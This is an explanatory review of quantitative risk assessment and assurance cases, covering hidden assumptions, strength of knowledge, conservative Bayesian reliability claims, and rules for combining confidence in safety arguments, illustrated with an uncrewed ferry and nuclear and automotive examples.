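Bani-Mustafa and colleagues tried the method on a flood assessment for a nuclear power plant, using models from the French electricity company EDF. They rated four of its ten assumptions as very critical. One was that analysts could extrapolate the probability of extreme floods from records containing no flood of that size. Experts saw a 50% chance that this assumption was wrong and thought the true probability could be 50% higher than assumed, but the margin was only 24%. Their strong knowledge of this deviation made the assumption more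 worrying, because it gave them good reason to think the assumption might fail. However, the researchers simplified the flood model and chose the safety limit for illustration, so their ratings demonstrate the method but do not establish whether the plant is safe.

Cautious assumptions need checking too. If a city is comparing two ferries and the analysts of one deliberately overestimate its collision rate, the city may choose the other ferry even if it is more dangerous. Rae and colleagues add that assumptions analysts consider cautious sometimes aren't.

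### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

The deviation method works only on assumptions that someone has listed. *Assumptions in quantitative risk assessments* (Flage and Askeland, 2020) distinguishes explicit assumptions, which analysts state to calculate a result, from tacit ones, which are hidden in the beliefs behind a judgement. For example, an expert may give a probability that relies on an unstated belief about how the system works.

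For the ferry, 200 encounters a year is an explicit assumption. A tacit one might be that paddlers will behave around a ferry with no crew as they did around the old ferry. They may have been used to making eye contact with its captain, or the captain may have shouted at them. This was left out of the assessment because it didn't occur to anyone that it was an assumption.

*A new framework to identify and assess hidden assumptions* (Langdalen, Abrahamsen and Abrahamsen, 2020) proposes a systematic way to look for such beliefs. An assurance case can also help, because the people writing it must state side claims. To justify using the old ferry's records, they would have to claim that encounters with the new ferry are similar, and a reviewer could ask whether paddlers would agree. Side claims can have tacit assumptions of their own, so this search never finishes.

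A risk calculation may not account for every known assumption. Bani-Mustafa and colleagues leave out assumptions about the model's structure and any that they can't express as a change in a number. Flage and colleagues accept that a probability will always depend on the available data and the current understanding of the phenomena.

An assumption may also be true at first and become false later. Eisinger, Hafver and colleagues (2025), in *Managing Assumptions in Climate Risk Assessments Using Assumption-Based Planning*, suggest monitoring assumptions over time, because a separate uncertainty analysis for each one quickly becomes impractical. They report a preliminary finding that flood risk assessments treat assumptions inadequately, which makes it hard to know which results to revise when something changes.

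### The same probability, two decisions

Flage and colleagues emphasise that $P(A \mid K_1)$ can equal $P(A \mid K_2)$ even when $K_1$ is strong and $K_2$ is weak. Suppose the ferry needs a backup brake, and the city will accept a probability of failure on demand no higher than one in 50. Two manufacturers each report one in 100. Brake A failed 100 times in 10,000 recorded stops on similar ferries. Brake B is new, and engineers got its figure by adapting a model of a brake for larger ships.

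If the city accepted both figures and had to choose tonight for a single use of the brake tomorrow, it would have no reason to prefer A. Some statisticians conclude that probability is the only measure of uncertainty anyone needs. Flage and colleagues concede that this is arguable when the person who assigns the probability also makes the decision. But city officials receive the probability from someone else, so they need to know how much weight to give it.

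They also have time to test. Suppose the engineers' judgement about B deserves as much weight as one failure in 100 recorded stops. The city can then add the results of 100 new test stops to each record:

| Failures in 100 new stops | New estimate for A | New estimate for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 1.00% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 1.03% | 2.5% |

No result could push A over the 2% limit, so testing A would be a waste of time. Four or more failures would push B over it, and on these numbers the chance of that is about 6%. The city should therefore accept A on its record and require a trial of B before buying it. If nobody can arrange a trial, the city has good reason to choose A at the same price, or to keep a crew member on board B until it has its own record.

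Deciding how much weight to give the engineers' judgement also takes judgement. The Flage–Aven criteria are useful because the city can use them to identify particular gaps in knowledge. For example, if the model of B leaves out salt water, 100 stops with a clean new brake won't be enough evidence, and the city should test one that has spent a winter in the harbour. Goerlandt and Reniers quote a simpler rule from other researchers, under which a risk moves up one category whenever knowledge is medium or weak. Using that rule would make the city more cautious about B but wouldn't help it work out what to investigate.

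### Does stronger knowledge reduce risk?

Haugen links assurance to risk through both claims and uncertainty. The link through uncertainty matters most for this question, because he includes uncertainty in his definition of risk and assurance can reduce the epistemic part of that uncertainty.

Like Flage and Aven, Haugen wants people to judge the strength of knowledge, but he concentrates on the process that produced it. He looks at the methods behind the evidence, the reasoning and independence of the people interpreting it, and the agreement among experts with different backgrounds. He also separates the intensity of testing, such as how many encounters the ferry runs, from its rigour, such as how closely people examine the video of each encounter. He rejects checklists that add up to a score, because experts have to judge the strength of knowledge as a whole and in the context of the project.

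*Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI* (Hafver, 2025), a presentation on assuring AI, similarly describes assurance as identifying stakeholders' objectives and gathering knowledge to reduce uncertainty. Hafver and Haugen both work at DNV, so this is not independent support for Haugen's account.

Haugen then claims that stronger knowledge reduces epistemic uncertainty "and, thereby, the risk". This makes sense if risk includes uncertainty about the consequences. Flage and Aven likewise hold that a measure which reduces uncertainty could count as risk reduction, even if the calculated risk barely changes. Haugen adds in a footnote that people can also reduce risk by changing the design or operating conditions, which affects the consequences or the aleatory uncertainty. These changes are matters for risk management.

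The claim is misleading if "risk" means how often kayakers will get hurt, because measuring the detector's miss rate at dusk doesn't change the cameras, the light or the kayaks. The estimate may also rise. If trials at dusk confirm a miss rate of one in 100, the engineers will know more but expect about twenty times as many collisions as before.

In fact, nobody can expect a test to lower an estimate on average. The engineers already expect brake B to fail once in 100 stops. One failure in the trial would leave the estimate at 1%, and the possible results above and below that balance out:

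$$E[P(A \mid K, \text{new data})] = P(A \mid K)$$

If they expected the trial to produce a lower estimate on average, they should already have lowered it.

Assurance can also increase uncertainty. DNV notes that inspections and tests may either reduce or increase uncertainty about a structure's strength. For the ferry, a trial might reveal a cluster of missed kayaks that nobody can explain, which would give engineers who had trusted their model less reason to trust any of its predictions.

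Knowledge reduces harm when somebody acts on it. Suppose the city buys brake B only if it fails no more than three times in the 100 test stops, and otherwise buys brake A. With the same numbers, a brake B that passes would fail on average about once in 115 uses, compared with once in 100 for one bought without a trial. The trial lets the city reject some of the bad brakes, without improving any of them.

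## How much does doubt about the argument add to the estimated risk?

The city has an estimate of one ferry collision in 500 years, or 0.002 a year, and an argument for believing it. Suppose officials think there is a 5% chance that the argument is wrong about dusk. If it is wrong, the ferry will have about 0.04 collisions a year. They can include this doubt in the estimate by weighting the two cases:

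$$0.95 \times 0.002 + 0.05 \times 0.04 = 0.0039$$

That is roughly one collision every 250 years. Allowing for a 5% doubt nearly doubles the expected number of collisions, so the ferry no longer meets the city's limit.

### When the doubt is larger than the estimate

The same calculation works for any risk estimate. If $H$ is the harm and $A$ means that the argument is sound, then

$$P(H) = P(H \mid A)\,P(A) + P(H \mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A)$$

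In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) applied this formula to catastrophes that experts consider extremely unlikely. They imagine a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is only $P(H \mid A)$, because no argument can fully account for its own mistakes. Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it is. The second term is then one in a million, so the total is about a thousand times the report's figure. If the report's figure were 10%, the same doubts would barely change the total.

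A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers which estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. They also cite hospital studies that imply dose errors in about 1–2% of drug administrations. Neither figure is an error rate for safety arguments, but in both cases the people who made the errors had good reasons to be careful.

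One of their examples is a safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator. Some people feared that it could create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of it. A central analysis in the report put the probability below two in a billion per year. That analysis had about 30 steps, and if each had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

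The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in its safety argument. The argument relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but nobody would be around to observe it if it hadn't. Their corrected calculation put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the reassuring conclusion apparently held up even though the argument was unsound.

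This makes $P(H \mid \neg A)$ the hardest number in the formula to estimate. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, and Ord and colleagues accept that people often have little idea how likely harm is when an argument fails. They suggest working backwards from the tolerable risk. Suppose better trials lower the ferry's estimate to 0.001 collisions a year, but officials still have a 5% doubt about the argument. The total stays within the limit of 0.002 if the ferry would have at most 0.021 collisions a year when the argument is wrong. The dusk scenario gives 0.04, so the officials can tell that the doubt is still too large without settling on an exact figure for $P(H \mid \neg A)$.

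Doubt about an argument could raise or lower a middling estimate, but when the argument gives a risk of one in a billion, almost any alternative is higher. Some doubt always remains, but Ord and colleagues argue that a risk can still be acceptable, because a second, independent argument reduces the chance that every argument is flawed, and a little remaining doubt can be tolerable if the stakes are low enough.

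### How low confidence can be

Ordinary engineering estimates have the same problem. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, argue that a risk assessment is incomplete unless it states how confident people are in its claims. They consider a safety function whose most likely probability of failure on demand is 0.003, well within the SIL 2 band of 0.001 to 0.01. The assessor describes their uncertainty about the true value with a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail towards high values.

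If the assessor is 67% confident that the function meets SIL 2 or better, the average of the distribution is 0.01, on the border with SIL 1. The average matters because it is the chance of failure on the next demand, given the assessor's uncertainty. It is more than three times the most likely value, 0.003, because the true probability could be ten times higher than that, which would add 0.027, but it can't be more than 0.003 lower.

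The log-normal curve is an assumption, although Bloomfield and colleagues got similar results with another lopsided distribution. They also asked 12 experts to judge a real safety function. Three had serious doubts and gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that it met SIL 2 or better, but their average failure rate was still about 0.01. The experiment was small, but it suggests that experts' uncertainty can be lopsided.

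IEC 61508 requires only 70% confidence in some hardware data. In the log-normal example, that level of confidence would leave the average very close to the SIL 1 border. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that when the case for a system is based mainly on a good development process, assessors should lower the claimed SIL by at least two levels.

### A bound from two numbers

Few experts can express their beliefs as a full probability distribution. They may only be able to say that they are 99% confident that the probability of failure on demand is below some value. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) shows what one can safely conclude from such a statement.

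They were partly responding to the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. Its software-based protection system originally needed a probability of failure on demand of at most $10^{-4}$. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this, so the licensing team reviewed the safety case for the whole plant and found that $10^{-3}$ would be enough. At one stage people seemed to reason that because they were fairly confident in $10^{-4}$, they could treat $10^{-3}$ as certain, but nobody had said how much confidence in $10^{-4}$ this required.

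Suppose an expert has doubt $x$ that the probability of failure is at most $y$. The chance of failure on a random demand is the average of the expert's distribution. To find the highest average consistent with the expert's statement, put each part of the belief at the worst value it allows. The share $1-x$ goes at $y$, and the share $x$ goes at 1, which means certain failure. The average is then

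$$(1-x)\,y + x \times 1 = x + y - xy$$

For Sizewell B, the claim $y$ is $10^{-4}$ and the result must be no more than $10^{-3}$. The doubt can then be at most about 0.0009, so the expert must be 99.91% confident. At 99% confidence, the bound is 0.0101, about ten times the limit. Strengthening the claim to $10^{-5}$ would barely lower the bound unless the doubt also fell, because the 1% doubt alone contributes 0.01.

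The weakness of the bound is the assumption that the system always fails if the claim is false. A protection system that misses the $10^{-4}$ target might achieve $2 \times 10^{-4}$, and a system that failed every time would hardly have survived its first day of testing. Bloomfield and colleagues mention the alternative of arguing that the claim can't be wrong by more than a factor of 100. At 99% confidence the bound would then be

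$$0.99 \times 10^{-4} + 0.01 \times 10^{-2} \approx 2 \times 10^{-4}$$

This is about fifty times lower, so the estimated risk depends heavily on how bad the system could be if the claim is false. But they warn that such a limit is harder to defend, because it is another claim about the system that people can also doubt.

### What a few successes can do

Test results offer a better solution. Bishop and colleagues used conservative Bayesian inference. They started from the few beliefs an expert can justify, used the test results to update every prior distribution that fits those beliefs, and reported the worst answer. Their table shows this answer for an expert who claims a probability of failure below 0.0005, at different levels of initial confidence in that claim.

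| Demands without failure | Worst case at 90% confidence | Worst case at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10045 | 0.01050 |
| 1 | 0.02682 | 0.00301 |
| 10 | 0.00424 | 0.00085 |
| 50 | 0.00128 | 0.00057 |
| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.00050 |

The first success rules out a system that always fails. After that, the worst possibility is a system that fails often enough to be dangerous but could still have passed every test so far. After $n$ successes, the failure probability of this worst case is about $1/(n+1)$, so the worst case becomes less dangerous with each test passed.

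By the same method, using the Sizewell figures, an expert with 99% confidence in $10^{-4}$ needs only four successful demands to bring the worst case below $10^{-3}$. An assessor who initially spread belief evenly over all values from 0 to 1 would need 998.

Nearly all of that reduction comes from the expert's judgement, which could be wrong. If the expert deserved only 90% confidence, the number of demands would be 44 instead of four. That is a large relative error, but an assessor can easily guard against it by running 50 tests. By 1,000 demands in the table, starting with 90% rather than 99% confidence makes little difference.

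However, no number of successes can lower the worst case below the value the expert originally claimed. The expert didn't say how their belief is spread below 0.0005, so the method places all of it at 0.0005. The expert could add a second claim about a much smaller value, but Bishop and colleagues note that people are very poor at judging such extremes.

### The chance that there are no faults

Experts may find it easier to judge whether a simple piece of software is completely correct. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, uses this to connect assurance with the probability of failure. He calls a system fault-free if its requirements match what the customer intended, its assumptions describe the world correctly, its specification meets the requirements, and its implementation meets the specification. A fault-free system never fails in the relevant sense. If $c$ is the confidence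 that a system is fault-free, and $q$ is its probability of failing on a demand if it has faults, total probability gives

$$P(\text{failure on a demand}) = (1-c)\,q$$

With 90% confidence that the system is free of faults, testing only has to show that $q$ is below $10^{-2}$ for the overall probability to be below $10^{-3}$. Without that confidence, testing would have to show that $q$ is below $10^{-3}$, which takes about ten times as many demands.

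This still can't justify the figure of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour that aircraft regulators associate with catastrophic failures. Rushby therefore goes back to the requirement behind the figure, which is that nobody should expect such a failure during the entire life of all aircraft of one type. The probability of surviving $n$ demands is

$$c + (1-c)(1-q)^n$$

Only the second term shrinks as $n$ grows. A system with a 90% chance of being fault-free has at least a 90% chance of never failing.

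Few passengers would be happy with the other 10%. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, show how a clean record reduces it. Take safety software in a fleet of cars, with 90% confidence that it is fault-free and one year of operation without a failure. Let $u$ be the probability that the fleet gets through a year if the software does have faults. The probability of getting through a second year of equal use is

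$$\frac{0.9 + 0.1u^2}{0.9 + 0.1u}$$

Nobody knows $u$, so they use the value that gives the lowest chance of a second clean year. If $u$ is close to 1, the faults rarely cause failures. If it is close to 0, faulty software would almost certainly have failed in the first year, so the clean record means the software is probably fault-free. The worst value is about 0.49, which gives a 97.4% chance of a second clean year. The chance of failure has fallen from at most 10% to at most 2.6%, without anyone having to estimate $u$.

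The benefit shrinks as people predict further ahead. Rushby considers the prediction well above the 90% floor once the clean record covers more than a tenth of the total period, but at exactly a tenth the formula gives only about 93%. An aircraft type might make a hundred million flights or more, but test flights might provide only a thousand. Rushby would therefore certify the aircraft for a short period with a small fleet, then use the record from that period to support a longer one with a larger fleet.

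In a later paper, *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2020) calls this the only credible scientific account he knows of how certification works in practice. It explains how regulators could reasonably approve aircraft without testing for $10^{-9}$. But the 90% is an assumption chosen to make the account work, and nobody measured it from certified aircraft. Strigini and Povyakalo acknowledge that general evidence about how well development methods prevent faults is not widely available. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) proposed experiments to test the theory, including the step from following a standard to confidence that the software has no faults.

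A single failure also refutes the argument, because it shows that the software is not fault-free. Strigini and Povyakalo see this as an advantage. If a supposedly faultless product fails, its owners normally withdraw it and look for the cause, and they should not keep relying on the old argument.

### When failures are expected

Machine learning systems fail in operation, and no one would give the ferry's detector a 90% chance of never missing a kayak. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) therefore extended conservative Bayesian inference to records that include failures. They also replaced confidence that the system is free from faults with confidence that it meets an engineering goal. For a self-driving car, much of this confidence could come from a simpler safety system that can stop the car without machine learning and that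 engineers can verify by conventional methods.

Zhao and colleagues asked how far self-driving cars must drive without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that they are as safe as human drivers, who had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A widely cited study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, used classical statistics, which ignore prior beliefs. Its method gives 275 million miles. Zhao and colleagues found that 69 million are enough for someone who is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than humans, while someone who is only 10% confident needs 476 million.

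In this case the initial judgement matters a lot, and checking it by driving is expensive. A company and a regulator could see the same clean record and reasonably disagree about whether the cars are ready. With this method, they can at least see that they disagree about the 90%, so the company knows it has to defend the evidence for its safety system.

An assessor who chooses a prior that looks cautious still needs to work out the worst case. For example, spreading belief about the failure rate evenly from 0 to 1 lets confidence grow quickly once tests succeed, because much of that belief is in very high failure rates, which are easy to rule out. Yet this prior seems very cautious, since it implies that an untested system fails half the time. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give an example in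 which an assessor wants 99% confidence that software will handle its next 46 demands. With the even prior, the assessor needs to see 4,602 successful demands. The assessor needs 46,861 in the worst case among all priors that place the same amount of belief as the even prior in each of three ranges: below $10^{-6}$, between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$, and above $10^{-4}$.

The worst-case prior also depends on which quantity is being estimated. A prior that gives the most pessimistic chance of failure on the next demand may give an optimistic chance of failure over the next thousand. Assessors therefore have to repeat the calculation for each quantity they want to report.

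### Doubts about the record itself

All these calculations assume that the tests represent service conditions and that someone notices every failure. Most also assume that the tests are independent. This can be badly wrong for the ferry, because 30,000 encounters with the same three kayaks on calm mornings are closer to a few independent tests than to 30,000.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) examines an assessor who doubts that the tests are independent. The assessor's confidence at first grows almost as quickly as it would with independent tests, but then it slows, peaks and eventually falls towards zero, even though the system never fails. The fall is strange but makes some sense, because an extremely long run of successes could come from a very safe system or from a dangerous one that keeps facing the same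 easy test.

The record may also lack detail. A ferry log might list four detector errors but not whether each was a missed kayak or a false alarm, although only a missed kayak is likely to hurt someone. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied this problem for the software that monitors a self-driving car and found that data with too little detail can lead assessors to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when they try to use the data cautiously. The operator should therefore record the type of each error from the start, since it may be impossible to reconstruct later.

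Even a detailed record describes only the conditions in which people collected it. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a self-driving car that has operated safely in winter and will now operate in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. In their numerical example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure provide only as much evidence as about 120 such summer scenarios, and further winter driving adds less and less.

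Even this modest credit requires a reason to believe that the new conditions are no worse. The ferry's engineers have no such reason, because kayaks are harder to see at dusk than in daylight. They therefore can't use this method to apply the results of their daylight trials to evening service.

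## How can confidence be traced from the evidence to the risk claim?

A 5% doubt about the ferry's safety argument nearly doubled the expected number of collisions, so it matters where the 5% comes from. An official could estimate it after reading the whole assurance case, but nobody else could check the estimate. The alternative is to judge each piece of evidence separately and calculate confidence in the main claim from those judgments. Researchers have proposed more than a dozen ways to do this, and they disagree about how doubt in one part of an argument should affect the conclusion.

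### Probability inside and outside a claim

The claim that the detector misses at most one kayak in 10,000 includes a probability. If an engineer is 95% confident in this claim, that 95% is a second probability, which describes the engineer's belief rather than the detector. Adding a radar to the ferry would change the first probability. Checking the trial videos again could change the second without changing how many kayaks the ferry misses.

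Engineers can often claim a stricter limit if they accept less confidence in it. The same trials might justify 95% confidence in a limit of one miss in 10,000, and 99% confidence in a limit of one in 1,000. Either statement could be right, but a city needs both the limit and the confidence level to tell how safe the ferry is.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, distinguish internal probabilities, which are part of a claim, from external ones, which express confidence in the argument for it. To establish a failure rate, they advise putting the rate inside the claim, because engineers can then support it with a theory suited to that system, such as a theory of reliability testing. External probabilities are usually rougher because they are calculated with the same general rules for every argument. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend them mainly for comparing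 arguments and deciding where more evidence would help.

### The first number

In Assurance 2.0, reviewers calculate numerical confidence in the argument as the last stage. They first check that the argument is logically sound, with evidence strong enough to accept each claim and reasoning that follows at each step. They also look for defeaters and resolve them. The aim is an "indefeasible" case, meaning that no credible new information would change the decision. Some doubts can remain, but only if people have examined them and found the risk negligible.

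Bloomfield and Rushby separate what people measured from what they want to conclude. For the ferry, the measured claim is that the detector missed no kayak in 30,000 trials, and the useful claim is that it misses at most one in 10,000. Tracing confidence starts with $P(C \mid E)$, the probability of the useful claim $C$ given the measured result $E$.

This probability can be high just because people already believed the claim. Reviewers therefore also check how well the evidence separates the claim from its opposite, using a measure such as

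$$\log \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \neg C)}$$

A month of service without a collision is about 1.003 times as likely for a ferry that has 0.002 collisions a year as for one that has 0.04. The logarithm of that ratio is close to zero, so the clean month provides almost no evidence. The 30,000 clean trials are about 19 times as likely for a detector that misses one kayak in a million as for one that misses one in 10,000.

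### Two simple rules

The claim that the ferry can stop before it reaches a kayak rests on three subclaims: the detector reports the kayak from 50 metres, the software reacts within two seconds, and the brakes stop a fully loaded ferry within 18 metres. The side claim is that these three subclaims are enough, which depends on whether the engineers used the right speed for the kayak. Suppose reviewers are 95% confident in each of the three subclaims and in the side claim.

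Bloomfield and Rushby originally offered two rules. The product rule multiplies the confidences, and the sum-of-doubts rule adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 1. For the three subclaims alone,

$$0.95^3 \approx 0.857 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 - (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.85$$

With the side claim included, the results are 0.81 and 0.80.

If the parts are independent, the product rule gives the exact chance that all of them are true. The sum-of-doubts rule doesn't require independence, because the chance that at least one part is false can never exceed the sum of each part's chance of being false. The two rules give nearly the same result here because the doubts are small, but the results diverge when the doubts are larger or more numerous.

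Both rules give very low confidence for large arguments. If every claim rests on three subclaims and a side claim, and reviewers have 99% confidence in each item at the bottom, the product rule gives 96% after one level, 85% after two, and less than 10% after four. Adding up the doubts gives zero confidence after four levels.

The basic calculation also ignores the structure of the argument, because it uses only the numbers at the bottom. This penalises engineers for working carefully. If the ferry's engineers split the claim about the brakes into separate claims about the motors, the batteries and the passenger load, each new claim adds a doubt, and total confidence falls unless the smaller claims are easier to believe. Aircraft standards are based on the assumption that smaller claims are easier to believe. At its higher levels, DO-178C requires developers to check the code against detailed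 requirements, and the detailed requirements against the general ones, because two small steps are easier to justify than one large one.

Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors correct for this with an adjustment factor, but someone has to choose the factor. They no longer recommend either rule for general use.

### Four ways to combine subclaims

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) replaces the two rules with a method that depends on why an argument has several subclaims. The method represents all the ways the main claim could be false as an area, and each subclaim removes part of that area. Confidence in the main claim then depends on how the removed parts overlap.

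In the formulas below, $c_i$ is the confidence in a subclaim and $d_i = 1 - c_i$ is the doubt. For a partition, $c_i$ is the confidence within one part, and $w_i$ is that part's share of the concern. Every subclaim, including the conditional ones, has 95% confidence. The final column multiplies the result by 0.95, the confidence in the side claim.

| Relation between subclaims | Ferry example | Formula | Subclaims only | With side claim |
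|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse | Trials, simulation and a sister ship's record each support the claim about the detector | $1 - d_1 d_2 d_3$ | 0.9999 | 0.95 |
| Partitioned | Separate subclaims cover sunshine, cloud and dusk | $w_1c_1 + w_2c_2 + w_3c_3$ | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Contained | One subclaim covers all weather, and the others only rain and fog | $\max(c_1, c_2, c_3)$ | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Cumulative | Detection, reaction and braking must all work | $c_1 \times P(c_2 \mid c_1) \times P(c_3 \mid c_1, c_2)$ | 0.857 | 0.81 |

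The same four judgements therefore give a confidence anywhere from 0.81 to 0.95. If a failed argument means 0.04 collisions a year, as in the dusk scenario, the risk is about one collision in 250 years at a confidence of 0.95 and about one in 110 years at 0.81.

The ferry's stopping argument is cumulative, so reviewers again multiply their confidence in the subclaims, but this time they allow for dependence between them. The detector and the braking software might share a computer. If the detector works on time, the computer is probably not overloaded, so the software is more likely to work too. Reviewers might then raise their confidence in the second subclaim from 95% to 98%, which raises the result for the three subclaims to 0.88.

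The diverse formula depends heavily on the subclaims being independent. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, two subclaims with 49% confidence each give a combined confidence of 74% if they are independent. The combined confidence is still 49% if their doubts overlap completely, and 98% if they remove entirely separate doubts. The contained formula is the cautious choice when nobody can justify independence, and Bloomfield and Rushby see little other use for it.

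Multiplying by the confidence in a side claim can also give odd results. In one example, testing gives 95% confidence that software contains no unreachable code, and an automatic analysis of the code gives 90%. Together these give 99.5%. Multiplying by 90% confidence in the side claim, that the two methods are independent and adequate, lowers the total to about 90%, which is less than testing gives alone. The multiplication treats a failed side claim as if it removed all support for the conclusion. But if the two methods merely shared some weaknesses, the tests would still provide some support.

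The partitioned formula needs care too. Suppose half of the concern is about sunshine, 30% about cloud and 20% about dusk, and confidence at dusk is only 50%. The weighted average is

$$0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.86$$

Reviewers have to know which claim they are assessing before they take an average. An average is a sensible measure of confidence that the detector will cope with the next kayak, because that kayak will arrive in only one kind of light. But it is the wrong measure if the claim is that the detector meets its target in every kind of light. That claim is false if the detector fails at dusk, so confidence in it can't be higher than 50%.

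For more complicated dependencies, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network, a diagram of which judgements influence which, with a table of probabilities for each. They built one for an argument that software is correct because it passed its tests. The weak point turned out to be an unsupported assumption that the test oracle, the means of deciding whether a test was passed, was right. The ferry's equivalent is whoever watches the trial videos and decides whether the detector missed a kayak. Bloomfield and Rushby invented the probabilities, and think the main benefit of building a network is that people have to consider the dependencies.

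### True, false or uncertain

Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic to assess confidence*, avoid numbers altogether. They object that the strength of the knowledge behind a figure is lost as soon as the figure enters a calculation. They label each claim true, false or uncertain, and use "true" or "false" only when the knowledge behind the label is strong. They adapted the strength-of-knowledge criteria from risk assessment for this purpose. Knowledge is strong if it passes all four of these tests:

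- Direction: the evidence points consistently one way, there is enough of it, it is representative, and people have looked for evidence against the claim.
- Interpretation: the meaning of the evidence is clear and uncontroversial, and people have looked for biases and tacit assumptions.
- Source: the source is trusted and has no conflict of interest, or a trusted party without one has verified the evidence.
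- Method: the method is recognised and correctly applied, or independent experts have examined a new method and found it suitable.

A claim that fails these tests can still serve as an assumption if someone can control whether it holds. For example, the ferry's engineers have run no trials at dusk, but the argument may assume daylight because the operator can keep the ferry in dock after four o'clock.

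The labels then move up the argument. If $A$ is the combined result of the subclaims and $B$ is the side claim, the conclusion $C$ is

$$C = \begin{cases} A & \text{if } B \text{ is true} \\ \text{uncertain} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose racing kayaks turn out to be faster than the engineers assumed. The side claim of the stopping argument is then false, but the ferry might still stop in time because the calculation included 5 metres of clearance. It is therefore better to call the argument's conclusion uncertain than to call it false or to give it zero confidence, as multiplying by an unsupported side claim would.

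Hafver and colleagues tried the rule on a machine-learning tool that detects cracks in photographs of a structure. The top claim is that the tool detects cracks as well as an expert who inspects the structure up close. The available evidence is a test in which the tool found cracks about as often as experts looking at the same photographs. Hafver and colleagues treated this knowledge as strong.

Hafver and colleagues found a defeater for the side claim that experts do as well with photographs as they do on site. Experts might see more cracks in person, where they can presumably move around and change the light. Nobody had the evidence to settle this, so the side claim was uncertain, which made the top claim uncertain too, despite the good test result. The argument also relied on the photographs covering at least the areas an expert would have inspected. Hafver and colleagues accepted this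 as an assumption because the people taking the photographs can check it.

In this example, the method located the problem exactly. Averaging confidence across the argument's claims might have hidden it, because the test score was excellent. More test photographs wouldn't have helped. Experts need to inspect a real structure, so that what they find there can be compared with what they find in pictures.

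Hafver and colleagues point out that the rule has a probabilistic version. If a probability of 0.5 stands for complete ignorance, then

$$P(C) = P(A)\,P(B) + 0.5\,(1 - P(B))$$

The ferry's stopping argument would score 0.84. Scores like this could help people find the uncertainties that matter most, but Hafver and colleagues warn against using them because the figures would look more precise than the knowledge supports. They would rather people keep working on an argument as long as anything in it is uncertain.

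The three labels have two problems. First, they ignore the accumulation of small doubts, which sum of doubts exaggerates. An argument with a hundred subclaims, each backed by strong knowledge, is labelled true, although the chance that at least one of them is wrong may be considerable. Second, one false subclaim is enough for the rule to label the conclusion false. If the brakes need 20 metres instead of 18, the conclusion is labelled false, even though the clearance would cover the difference. Hafver and colleagues had not yet tested the method on real cases, so it is unclear how often either problem would mislead anyone.

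### Separating ignorance from disbelief

Subjective logic keeps the numbers but adds a place for ignorance. Each opinion about a claim has three parts that add up to 1: belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$. With $r$ pieces of evidence for the claim and $s$ against it,

$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

The 2 is a conventional setting that determines how fast uncertainty shrinks as evidence accumulates. Someone with no evidence has the opinion (0, 0, 1), while someone with 49 observations for the claim and 49 against has (0.49, 0.49, 0.02). If they start from an even chance, both would give the claim a probability of 0.5, but their uncertainty values of 1 and 0.02 show that only the second person has evidence.

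*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) assigns such an opinion to every claim, assumption and piece of evidence in an argument, and an operation to every link. One operation combines subclaims that must all hold, another combines alternatives, and a third merges independent evidence for the same claim. Each link also needs two opinions of its own, which serve the same purpose as a side claim: how far to believe the conclusion if the premise is true, and how far if it is false.

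The worked example is an argument that a system is safe because engineers have dealt with two hazards. For the first hazard, one line of support has good evidence and the other has none. For the second, either of two safety measures would be enough. The three pieces of evidence have beliefs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, which give the top claim a belief of 0.74, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21. Perfect evidence would raise belief only to 0.86, because some uncertainty remains about the links in the argument. More tests can't raise it further, so anyone who wants more confidence has to justify the reasoning better.

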